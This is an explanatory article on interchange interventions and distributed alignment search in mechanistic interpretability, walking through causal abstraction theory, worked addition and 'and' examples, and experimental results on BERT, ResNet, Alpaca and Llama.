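# Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search in neural networks

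## How swapping activations tests a hypothesized algorithm

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a trained neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the state that a different input produces, and observes the output. A correct hypothesis about the network's algorithm predicts the result of every such swap. Distributed alignment search uses optimization to find which part of the internal state to swap. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behavior by the computations inside it.

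A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. On a given input, each neuron outputs a number called its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector that the next layer takes as input. Anyone with access to the network can record every activation and overwrite any of them during a run. But although the activations fully determine the output, a person can't tell from a list of them what principle the network follows or whether it will handle an unfamiliar input the same way.

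Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford University developed the method from 2020 on. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention under that name and conceded that it was "not yet formally grounded". In causality research, Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) had already defined when a coarse causal description of a system is faithful to a detailed one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) provided the formal grounding by applying that theory to neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalized the theory to include many other interpretability techniques as special cases.

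Many researchers call this operation activation patching. Geiger and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that some of them also use that name for setting activations to zero or to an average, and propose using "interchange intervention" only for the swap.

### Right answers and the method behind them

A network that always outputs the sum of three digits x, y and z could compute it in several ways. It might add x and y first and then add z, start with y and z, or add all three in a single step. These procedures give the same answer on every input, so testing the network's outputs can't show which one it uses.

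Even harder behavioral tests give limited evidence about a model's internal structure. In the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain "not", then tested them on words that had never appeared with "not" in that training. The models did well, but the researchers called this weak evidence about the models' internals because no formal relationship connects success on such a test with any particular internal structure.

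To test a guess about the network's method, researchers first write it as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. If the guess is that the network starts with x and y, the model needs one intermediate variable.

S = x + y

output = S + z

A causal model also determines the output after an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value. Intervening on S replaces its rule with that value and leaves the other rules unchanged. The experiment performs the matching intervention on the network.

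### The addition example

In the 2021 paper's worked example, the researcher runs the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) and replaces activations in that run with activations from the source input (4, 5, 6).

In the causal model, the base gives S = 3 and an output of 6, while the source gives S = 9 and an output of 15. If we run the model on the base but set S to 9, its value on the source, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

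Suppose that a group of neurons, L, holds the intermediate sum. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations at L, then runs it on the base, replacing the activations at L with the recorded ones. The later layers compute as usual from this mixture of activations. If L plays the role of S, the network must output 12, which it does not output on either input without the swap. An output of 6 would mean that the change at L made no difference. An output of 15 would suggest that L carries the whole answer.

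One match proves little, because different hypotheses can predict the same output. Here, the swap would also give 12 if L held y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z (2 + 4 + 6). A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the method uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, so the predicted output is 14 if L holds x + y, 12 if it holds y + z, and 13 if it holds x + z.

Geiger and colleagues therefore require agreement on every pair of base and source. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs. The causal model in the 2021 paper also has a second intermediate variable, w, which copies z, and another location in the network must pass the same test for w. If both locations pass on all pairs, the causal model correctly describes how the network adds.

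### Alignment, causal abstraction and the accuracy score

The claim that L holds S is part of an alignment, which is a hypothesis about which part of the network holds which variable of the causal model. An alignment also includes a translation from activations to the values of the variables. For inputs and outputs, the translation is known in advance because it follows from how people encode the task. For intermediate variables, the 2025 paper builds the translation from ordinary runs by pairing the activations at L on each input with S's value on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations at L but different values of S, no translation exists and the alignment is wrong.

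Beckers and Halpern's theory sets out what a good alignment has to achieve. One of their examples is an election with 99 voters. A detailed causal model has one variable per voter. A coarse model has one variable for the number of votes in favor in each of three blocs of 33, and one for the winner. Forcing all 33 votes in a bloc corresponds to setting that bloc's total in the coarse model. Forcing only voter 3 to vote in favor has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it doesn't fix the bloc's total. Beckers and Halpern also warn against replacing several variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

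In a neural network the neurons take the place of the voters and the variables of the causal model take the place of the blocs. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. As an equation, for every input x and every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the causal model:

translation of (network run on x under i) = causal model run on (translation of x) under (translation of i)

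Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. The version used here, constructive abstraction, gives each causal variable its own separate group of neurons. Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful version in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a theory paper, also singles it out as particularly useful for AI models. The causal model can leave out neurons that belong to no group, which is how a model with a handful of variables can describe a densely connected network.

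Networks that have learned a complicated task rarely agree perfectly with the causal model, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on those pairs is just ordinary accuracy. A network that answers every input correctly can still have a low IIA on pairs of different inputs.

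The score can be misleading because a location that plays no part in the computation can still pass many swaps. If base and source have the same value of S, the causal model predicts no change in output, and swapping an irrelevant location produces none. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to what they called impactful pairs, in which the swap changes the causal model's output.

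### What a swap shows that a probe cannot

A more common way to look for information inside a network is to train a probe, a classifier that learns to predict some quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can predict x + y from the activations at L, then L contains that information, but the network may not use it. The 2021 paper shows this with a network small enough to check by hand.

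The network has three hidden neurons, which compute x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output is a weighted sum of the three, with weights 0, 1 and 0, so it is always correct. A probe recovers x + y from the first neuron without error, but that neuron has no effect on the output because its weight is zero. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping the first neuron changes its activation from 3 to 9 and leaves the output at 6, whereas the causal model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Over all million pairs, the first neuron's interchange intervention accuracy is 6.7 percent, which is the share of pairs in which base and source happen to have the same x + y. The network adds all three digits in one step and does not use the sum that the probe finds.

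Another small network in the same paper does follow the causal model. Its first and third hidden neurons both compute x + y, the second computes z, and the output weights are 1, 1 and 0. A probe does equally well on the first and third neurons. Swapping the first yields 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted, while swapping the third leaves the output at 6. Geiger and colleagues prove that the causal model is a constructive abstraction of this network, with the first neuron in the role of S and the second in that of w.

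Probes are still useful for choosing which groups of neurons to test, since there are far too many to test each one by swapping activations. Stanford AI Lab describes using probes this way, along with methods that estimate how much each part of a network contributes to the output.

### Why single neurons can be the wrong place to look

So far each variable has had its own neurons, but training a network doesn't ensure this. Researchers have known since the 1980s that one neuron can help represent several concepts, and that one concept can be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that computes "and" to show how this affects the swap test.

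The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has two hidden neurons:

h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

It answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. Its answers are right on all four inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
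| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | true |

The causal model has two intermediate variables. V1 copies the first input, and V2 copies the second. The model's output is V1 AND V2. The obvious alignment pairs h1 with V1 and h2 with V2.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), V1 in the causal model changes from false to true, V2 stays true, and the output becomes true. In the network, h1 changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8, about −0.26, so the network outputs "false".

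The swap fails because the first input affects both neurons. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 should add 0.94 to h1 and 0.34 to h2, but swapping h1 alone leaves out the 0.34, which is exactly the difference between −0.26 and the required +0.08.

This is the only failure among the sixteen possible pairs for that swap, so its IIA is 15/16, or 94 percent. However, a network that answered "false" after every swap would score 75 percent. On the four impactful pairs, swapping h1 succeeds three times. Treating h2 as V1 instead fails on five of the sixteen pairs, so neither neuron corresponds to V1.

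Yet the network has a tidy structure, visible from another angle. Plot h1 and h2 as the coordinates of a point in a plane. The formulas above then describe a rotation: the network turns the point (x1, x2) by 20 degrees. Turning it back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, y1 and y2, that are equal to x1 and x2. The repaired experiment makes the swap in those coordinates:

1. Rotate the hidden activations of both runs back by 20 degrees. The base gives (0, 1) and the source gives (1, 1).
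2. Replace the first coordinate of the base by that of the source. The base becomes (1, 1).
3. Undo the rotation. The hidden activations are now h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28.
4. Let the network finish its run. The output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8, about +0.08, and the answer is "true".

For both V1 and V2, all sixteen pairs now give the output the causal model predicts, so IIA is 100 percent. The earlier failure was due to the choice of axes, since only the description of the activations has changed and the network is the same.

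The directions in which a swap takes place span a subspace of the activation space. Here the subspace is a single direction that runs diagonally to both neurons' axes; in a larger layer it may have dozens or hundreds of dimensions. The alignment map is the function that re-describes the activations before the swap, in this case the rotation. It must be invertible so that the experimenter can return to the network's own coordinates afterwards. Rotations are the usual choice, but Geiger and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the theory should not require them, because some networks may store variables in a form that only a non-linear map can separate.

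### Distributed alignment search

The researchers know the correct rotation angle in the "and" network because they set the weights themselves. When a network has learned its weights from data, they have to find the rotation. Before 2023, researchers usually tested groups of neurons one after another. A layer of 768 neurons, as in the basic version of the language model BERT, has 2^768 possible groups, and even a complete search of them would miss every direction that runs diagonally to the neuron axes. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, learns the rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks.

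The search rests on a general form of the rotated swap, the distributed interchange intervention. Write h(b) for the activations of the chosen layer on the base b, and h(s1), …, h(sk) for its activations on k sources, one for each variable under test. R is the rotation. The rotated space divides into perpendicular subspaces numbered 0 to k, and Pj is the operation that keeps the part of a vector lying in subspace j and sets the rest to zero. The network then continues its run on the base with these activations:

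h_new = R⁻¹ [ P0 R h(b) + P1 R h(s1) + … + Pk R h(sk) ]

Subspace 0 keeps its value from the base, and each other subspace takes its value from its own source. In the "and" example with one source, P0 R h(b) is (0, 1) and P1 R h(s1) is (1, 0). Their sum is (1, 1), which R⁻¹ maps to (0.60, 1.28), as before.

The search itself runs as follows.

1. Draw a base and one or more sources, and choose the variables to swap.
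2. Carry out the swap in the causal model and record its output. This counterfactual output serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand.
3. Carry out the distributed interchange intervention on the network with the current R, which starts out arbitrary.
4. Measure how far the network's output is from the correct answer.
5. Adjust R slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with new inputs.

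The quantity to minimize is a sum over bases and sources:

Loss(R) = Σ CE( network's output on b after the distributed swap, causal model's output on b after the matching swap )

CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predictions expressed as probabilities. When the causal model gives one definite answer, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. If the answer is "true" and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the swap adds 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61. Cross-entropy changes smoothly as R changes, whereas IIA only counts hits and misses and so provides no useful gradient for optimizing R.

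The search changes only R, while the network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. The software keeps R orthogonal (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), so it preserves lengths and angles and loses no information. This leaves one angle to learn in two dimensions and 294,528 free parameters for 768 activations. Interchange intervention training (IIT), a related technique from 2022, uses the same kind of loss but fixes the alignment and trains the network's weights.

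Researchers still have to choose the layer at which to intervene, the number of dimensions for each variable and, in a language model, the position in the text. A later variant called Boundless DAS learns the number of dimensions too. In practice, researchers repeat the search for several layers and sizes and compare the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of each.

The biggest decision is which causal model to test. DAS looks for the best rotation for the algorithm it is given but can't propose a better algorithm, so testing a rival hypothesis requires a separate search. Because DAS tunes R to make these swaps succeed, the score also has to be interpreted differently than it would be for a location fixed in advance. Critics have questioned whether success after such a search shows that the algorithm was in the network at all.

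## Experiments on networks trained for a single task

The first large experiments with interchange interventions used networks trained on a single artificial task. The examples for such a task follow explicit rules, so researchers can write down an algorithm that solves it and test whether a network uses that algorithm.

### Sentences with several quantifiers (2021)

Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI) is a set of artificial sentence pairs full of words such as "every", "some" and "not". The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The test sentences are as hard as possible while still solvable by a learner that memorizes how small phrases combine.

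In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues compared two networks on this task. BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, reached 88.5 percent accuracy after further training on MQNLI. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, reached 46.3 percent.

The causal model works upward from words to sentences, comparing matching phrases. "Stale bread" entails "bread", so "eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread", and so on until the model has the relation between the full sentences. Each of these relations is an intermediate variable, and the researchers tested them one at a time.

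For example, an intervention can test whether a location in the network holds the relation between the object noun phrases. In the base pair, "some baker eats some stale bread" entails "some baker eats some bread". The source pair reverses the object phrases, with "bread" first and "stale bread" second. If the location holds the relation, copying its activations from the source should change the answer to "neutral", because someone who eats bread isn't necessarily eating stale bread.

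The researchers took 1,000 examples and paired each one as a base with each one as a source, for a million ordered swaps. They then looked for the largest subset of examples within which every swap agreed with the causal model. This measure is stricter than an average because a single failure disqualifies a subset, and a subset of 100 examples involves 9,900 swaps between different examples. On any subset that passes, the causal model describes the network exactly, at least for the tested variable.

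For the object noun phrase, BERT had locations where the swaps agreed consistently, but only on part of the 1,000 examples. The BiLSTM showed no such structure. Probes could read the relation from almost every location tested, while swaps worked in only a few, so probes alone would have given a researcher little idea of where in BERT the relation affects the answer.

The abstraction therefore held for only some of the causal model's variables and only some of the inputs. It could hardly have held for every input, because BERT gets more than a tenth of the test examples wrong, and on those its output already differs from the causal model's before any intervention. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this problem by using different causal models to describe the same network on different inputs.

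### Training a network to pass the swap test (2022)

If BERT represents the relation between phrases only partially, training it to represent the relation fully might improve its performance on the task. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this by turning the swap test into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT). The researchers choose a causal model and decide in advance which neurons should hold which variable. They then adjust the network's weights to reduce the same kind of loss that DAS later reduced by adjusting a rotation.

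The loss is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each swap. If the loss is zero, every swap gives the predicted output and the causal model is an abstraction of the network. The loss can still be above zero when every swap gives the predicted output, because cross-entropy also penalizes correct answers given with low confidence.

Ordinary training traces the error backward from the output to calculate how each weight contributed to it. After a swap, the activations come from two runs, so the backward pass splits at the swapped location. One branch follows the copied activations into the run on the source, and the other follows the remaining activations into the run on the base. Both branches can correct the weights below the swap. Without the source branch, the network would learn to use whatever information is at the chosen location but would not be trained to put the right information there.

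The paper illustrates this with a small "and" network, different from the rotated one described earlier:

h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2

h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1 is above zero, and it is right on all four inputs. With 16 ordered pairs and two variables, there are 32 swaps. Six fail, so the IIA is 81.25 percent. That figure overstates the network's success, because eight of the swaps should give "true" and only two do. In those two, base and source are both (1, 1), so the swap changes nothing.

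One of the failures has base (0, 1) and source (1, 0). Swapping h1 gives 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, or "false", where the causal model predicts "true". A single training step on this swap makes these changes:

- The weight from x1 to h1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5012. This correction comes through the source run.
- The weight from x2 to h2 rises from 0.50 to 0.5512. This correction comes through the base run.
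- The constant moves from −1 to −0.9488, and the weights on h1 and h2 in the final sum rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256.

The same swap now gives about +0.13. All 32 swaps succeed, and the four ordinary answers are still correct. This network is too small for any weight to receive both corrections, but in a deeper network, the weights in the shared lower layers receive both.

### Digits that point to other digits

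The first of the paper's three benchmarks, MNIST-PVR, shows four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the correct answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left digit; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right digit. The training images never show a 1, 2 or 3 at top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at bottom right. The test images contain these missing combinations, so a network should do well on them only if it has learned the general rule rather than memorized cases.

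Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and assigned each quadrant of an early layer to the digit in the same quadrant of the image. They compared interchange intervention training (IIT) with two other ways of using the same causal model. Multi-task training adds small classifiers that predict each digit from its assigned quadrant, and uses their errors to update the network. Data augmentation pastes a quadrant of one image into another and labels the result using the causal model.

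| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Test IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| IIT without typed variables | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT with multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |

Every version scored above 99 percent on its training data. "Typed" variables are variables of the same kind, here the four digits in an image, whose values can move between positions. With typing, a swap can take the activations for a 3 at bottom left and insert them at top right. Without it, top right only receives activations from another image's top right, where a 3 never occurs. Untyped IIT probably fails so completely because no swap in its training covers the cases in the test.

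Data augmentation, which also moves digits between positions, comes within about three points of plain IIT. So most of the improvement over standard training seems to come from exposure to the missing combinations, and a smaller part from intervening inside the network. Multi-task training makes the digits readable at the right places but doesn't improve test accuracy on its own, which fits the earlier point that information can be present without playing the intended role.

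The standard network's interchange intervention accuracy was already 88.8 percent on training data. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the design of ResNet, whose early layers process each region of an image locally. Assigning the variables to layers near the output didn't work.

### Following commands in a grid world

In ReaSCAN, the second benchmark, a network receives a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and a small grid world, and must output the sequence of actions that carries out the command. The causal model extracts the target's size, color and shape, locates the target, and computes its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. The researchers reserved a fixed slice of the network's activations for each of these three properties and two distances.

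They tested four kinds of novelty. In the color test, the network has seen yellow circles and red squares but no command about a yellow square. The size test does the same with small cylinders. In the direction test, the target lies to the agent's southwest, which never happens in training. The length test requires 11 to 13 actions after training on at most 10. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three training runs.

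| Training method | New color | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| IIT | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| IIT with multi-task | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

IIT clearly helps with new sizes, but multi-task training alone does slightly better on new colors. Even the combined method fails on most new directions and lengths, with an IIA of only 11.8 percent for directions and 8.5 percent for lengths. The guarantee from a loss of zero covers only the inputs used to compute the loss, so the network need not keep the same structure on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues also found that results depended substantially on which activations they assigned to each variable, and they had no rule for choosing well.

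### Right answers without the expected structure

The third benchmark was MQNLI again, this time with a single variable, the relation between the two verb phrases including their objects. The researchers assigned it to BERT's vector at the first sentence's verb and tried six layers. From layer 6 onward, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100 percent, so teaching BERT the relation did solve the task.

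Data augmentation also solved the task. The researchers exchanged verb phrases between examples and relabeled the results, and a BERT trained on this data answered perfectly but had a very low IIA. A network can therefore reach full accuracy on this task without representing the relation where the causal model's variable is supposed to be. The network may still compute the relation somewhere else, or spread it over directions that swapping whole vectors at one word misses.

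*InterpBench* (2024) points out that a network can score high after IIT while parts outside the alignment still affect its output, because IIT does not constrain those parts. The paper's remedy, Strict IIT, adds a loss term that penalizes the network if swaps at those parts change its answer.

### Hierarchical equality (2023)

In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks that had each been trained for one of two tasks. The first task was hierarchical equality, which psychologists use to study relational reasoning.

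The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is "true" if the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

output = ( (w = x) = (y = z) )

The correct label is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). Each object is a random vector of numbers. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers until it labeled every test example correctly, including examples with objects it had never seen.

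The natural causal model computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. With base (A, A, B, B) and source (C, D, E, E), replacing the base's left relation with the source's changes it from equal to unequal, so the output should become "false". The experiments also test a causal model whose only variable is the left relation and one whose only variable is the identity of the first object. All three models give the right answer on every input. The scores below are for the first hidden layer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

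| Causal model | DAS, best setting | Nearest neuron-aligned alignment | Brute-force search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Left equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

DAS found a perfect alignment for the natural model in a layer of 16 neurons, using eight dimensions per relation. Two dimensions per relation were enough for a score of 0.97. The best score was 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third, presumably because the network has already combined the two relations by then. The causal model with only the left relation also scored high, as expected, because it is the natural model with one variable left out. The model that keeps the first object's identity until the last step is the real alternative to the natural model, and it scored no better than chance.

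Some of the gap between the brute-force search (0.60) and DAS (1.00) reflects a limited search rather than the benefit of rotating. The brute-force search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, although the order of neurons in such a layer has no meaning. The "nearest" alignment, which rounds the rotation that DAS found to the neuron axes, scored 0.73, so the brute-force search had missed better groups of neurons.

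### An entailment variable that comes apart

The second task, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the entailment, so not playing an instrument entails not playing a sitar, but not the other way around. The causal model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second.

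Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it made no errors on the test set, then ran DAS on the vector of a special token at the start of the input, which BERT uses for its final classification. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA reached 1.00. The nearest alignment based on individual neurons scored 0.51.

These results suggest that BERT computes an entailment relation in the same way that the small network computes equality. The researchers then kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within the subspace for the relation, to test whether half of that subspace's dimensions could represent the identity of a single word or object.

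Suppose the base words are "dog" and "animal", and the source's second word is "poodle". If the subspace stores the two words separately, an intervention should be able to replace "animal" with "poodle" and keep "dog", which changes the relation because a dog need not be a poodle. If the subspace stores only whether one word entails the other, there is no separate word to replace.

For BERT, this second search reached an IIA of 0.98. The apparent entailment variable was, in the paper's terms, a data structure holding two word identities, from which the network must later compute the relation. For the equality network, the same procedure scored about 0.5, because the network had retained the fact that two objects were equal but not their identities.

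The 0.98 may still overstate the finding slightly. To avoid unclear cases such as "car" and "tree", the researchers chose replacement words that were always more general or more specific than the word they were paired with, so a subspace that encoded only how general each word is could pass the test. The result does show that the two words make separable contributions, which is enough to reject a single entailment value.

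Geiger and colleagues calculated the scores for both tasks on the data they used to train the rotation, and reported the best of three runs. Later studies often keep separate data for the final score. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which uses DAS to look for counting variables, trains on 10,000 interventions and reports IIA on held-out ones.

### Running the search on untrained networks

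Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the hierarchical equality task, to check whether it can find a convincing alignment where none exists. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but the IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers had predicted this rise because more random neurons give the search more accidental structure to exploit.

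They took the experiment as evidence that DAS can't build entirely new behavior out of random structure. That reading is reasonable for their own equality networks, which have 16 or 32 neurons per layer. It is weaker for large networks, where the control itself shows that a score can rise without any training on the task. The paper has no matching control for BERT, whose vectors of 768 numbers give DAS a much larger space to search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) later repeated the equality experiment with more flexible alignment maps and also tested randomly initialized language models.

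### Comparing rival algorithms

A perfect score for one causal model is more informative when other plausible models fail the same test. Artificial tasks make this comparison possible because researchers know several algorithms that solve them. In the equality network, the scores were clearly different, at 1.00 for the two relations and 0.52 for the first object's identity. But in BERT, a causal model whose only variable is the identity of one word scored 0.96, close to the 1.00 for entailment, and researchers needed the second rotation to explain why both scored so high.

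*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there is no systematic method for choosing which candidates to test, and that even for the simple hierarchical equality task, the researchers compared only three.

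## Experiments on general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model is trained on large amounts of varied text, not specifically for the task under study, so researchers have less reason to expect that it uses any of the algorithms they write down for solving the task. The search is also much larger, because a variable in the algorithm could be represented at any layer and any token (a word or piece of a word), in a subspace of any size. Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, has 32 layers and represents each token by a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output.

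With the original DAS, a thorough search of a single vector of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 runs, one for each subspace size. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation.

### How Boundless DAS learns the size

Boundless DAS numbers the rotated coordinates and gives each variable a block of neighboring ones. The two ends of the block are adjustable. Gradient descent can't move a sharp edge, because a tiny shift usually changes nothing about which coordinates are inside, so the edges start out blurred. Coordinate k gets a weight between 0 and 1:

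weight of k = σ((k − start) / β) × σ((end − k) / β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The temperature β sets how blurred the block's edges are. For a block from 0 to 100 with β = 50, coordinate 90, just inside the block, has a weight of 0.47, and coordinate 110, just outside it, has a weight of 0.41. With β = 1, the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0.

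With M for the list of weights and ∘ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the blurred swap with one source is:

h_new = R⁻¹ [ (1 − M) ∘ R h(b) + M ∘ R h(s) ]

The search otherwise follows the same steps as the original DAS, with these changes:

- The swap mixes base and source according to the weights. A coordinate with weight 0.47 that is 2 in the base and 10 in the source becomes 5.76.
- Each correction adjusts the ends of the block as well as the rotation.
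- β falls over the course of training, so that the mixture approaches a real swap.
- For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

In the Alpaca runs where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. In the other runs, the number of dimensions assigned to each variable shrank to zero.

Researchers still have to repeat the search at different layers and tokens. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) shortens this process with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. It uses the technique to find the places where swaps change the output most nearly as the causal model predicts. Running DAS only in those places was nearly as accurate as a full search and took about a quarter of the time on one task and a twentieth on another.

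### Judging prices in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to answer "yes" if an amount was between two prices and "no" otherwise. Prices ran from $0.00 to $9.99, and the two prices were $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made errors when the gap was smaller or larger. Within these limits, its accuracy was 85 percent.

The researchers tested four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

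- **Lower bound:** one true-or-false variable for whether the amount is above the lower price.
- **Both bounds:** a second such variable for whether the amount is below the upper price.
- **Midpoint:** a variable for the middle of the range. The model then compares the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- **Range identity:** one variable that carries both prices to the final step.

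Suppose the base question is whether $3.50 is between $1.30 and $8.55, and the source question is whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00. If the swapped subspace holds the result of the lower-bound check, the base's answer should change to "no", since $1.00 is below $2.00. If the subspace holds the range, the answer should stay "yes", since $3.50 is between $2.00 and $6.00.

| Causal model | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
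|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Range identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two causal models are compatible, because the lower-bound model is the both-bounds model with one variable left out. The other two scored only about 0.1 higher than a random rotation. Swapping the bound checks worked best around layer 10, a token or two after the amount, and the model seems to copy their results to the final token later.

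Wu and colleagues then kept the learned alignment fixed and changed the prompts. An alignment trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. IIA for both bounds was 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The subspace therefore seems to hold the result of a comparison, since particular prices or answer words do not explain its effect.

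These transfer tests matter because a flexible search can succeed by accident. The researchers also ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA reached 0.69 at some tokens, slightly above the 0.66 that always giving the most common answer would score. The search could also find a subspace that pushed the model toward the words "dog" and "give". But IIA fell to zero on every transfer test and on a second random network.

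On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca answers wrongly, IIA for both bounds was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly miss the right output.

A high score supports the tested causal model on the tested inputs, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even an IIA of 100 percent wouldn't rule out other correct descriptions of the language model. A low score doesn't prove that a variable is absent, because the language model might store it in a non-linear form that a rotation can't isolate. The experiment is evidence against the midpoint and range-identity models as tested, but an algorithm that nobody has proposed could also fit.

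### DAS compared with other methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared DAS with four other ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest swaps the whole vector. The other three learn a mask, which selects some components of the vector and leaves the rest alone. The components can be:

- single neurons
- principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
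- features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once

One task was a multiple-choice question about an object's color. The causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. If the correct option is second in the source, and the source uses different letters from the base, swapping in the source's position should produce the letter of the base's second option. Swapping in the source's letter should produce that letter instead. Another task asked for facts about cities, and the swap had to change one fact without changing the others.

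The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Option's position | Option's letter | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Mask on principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
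| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

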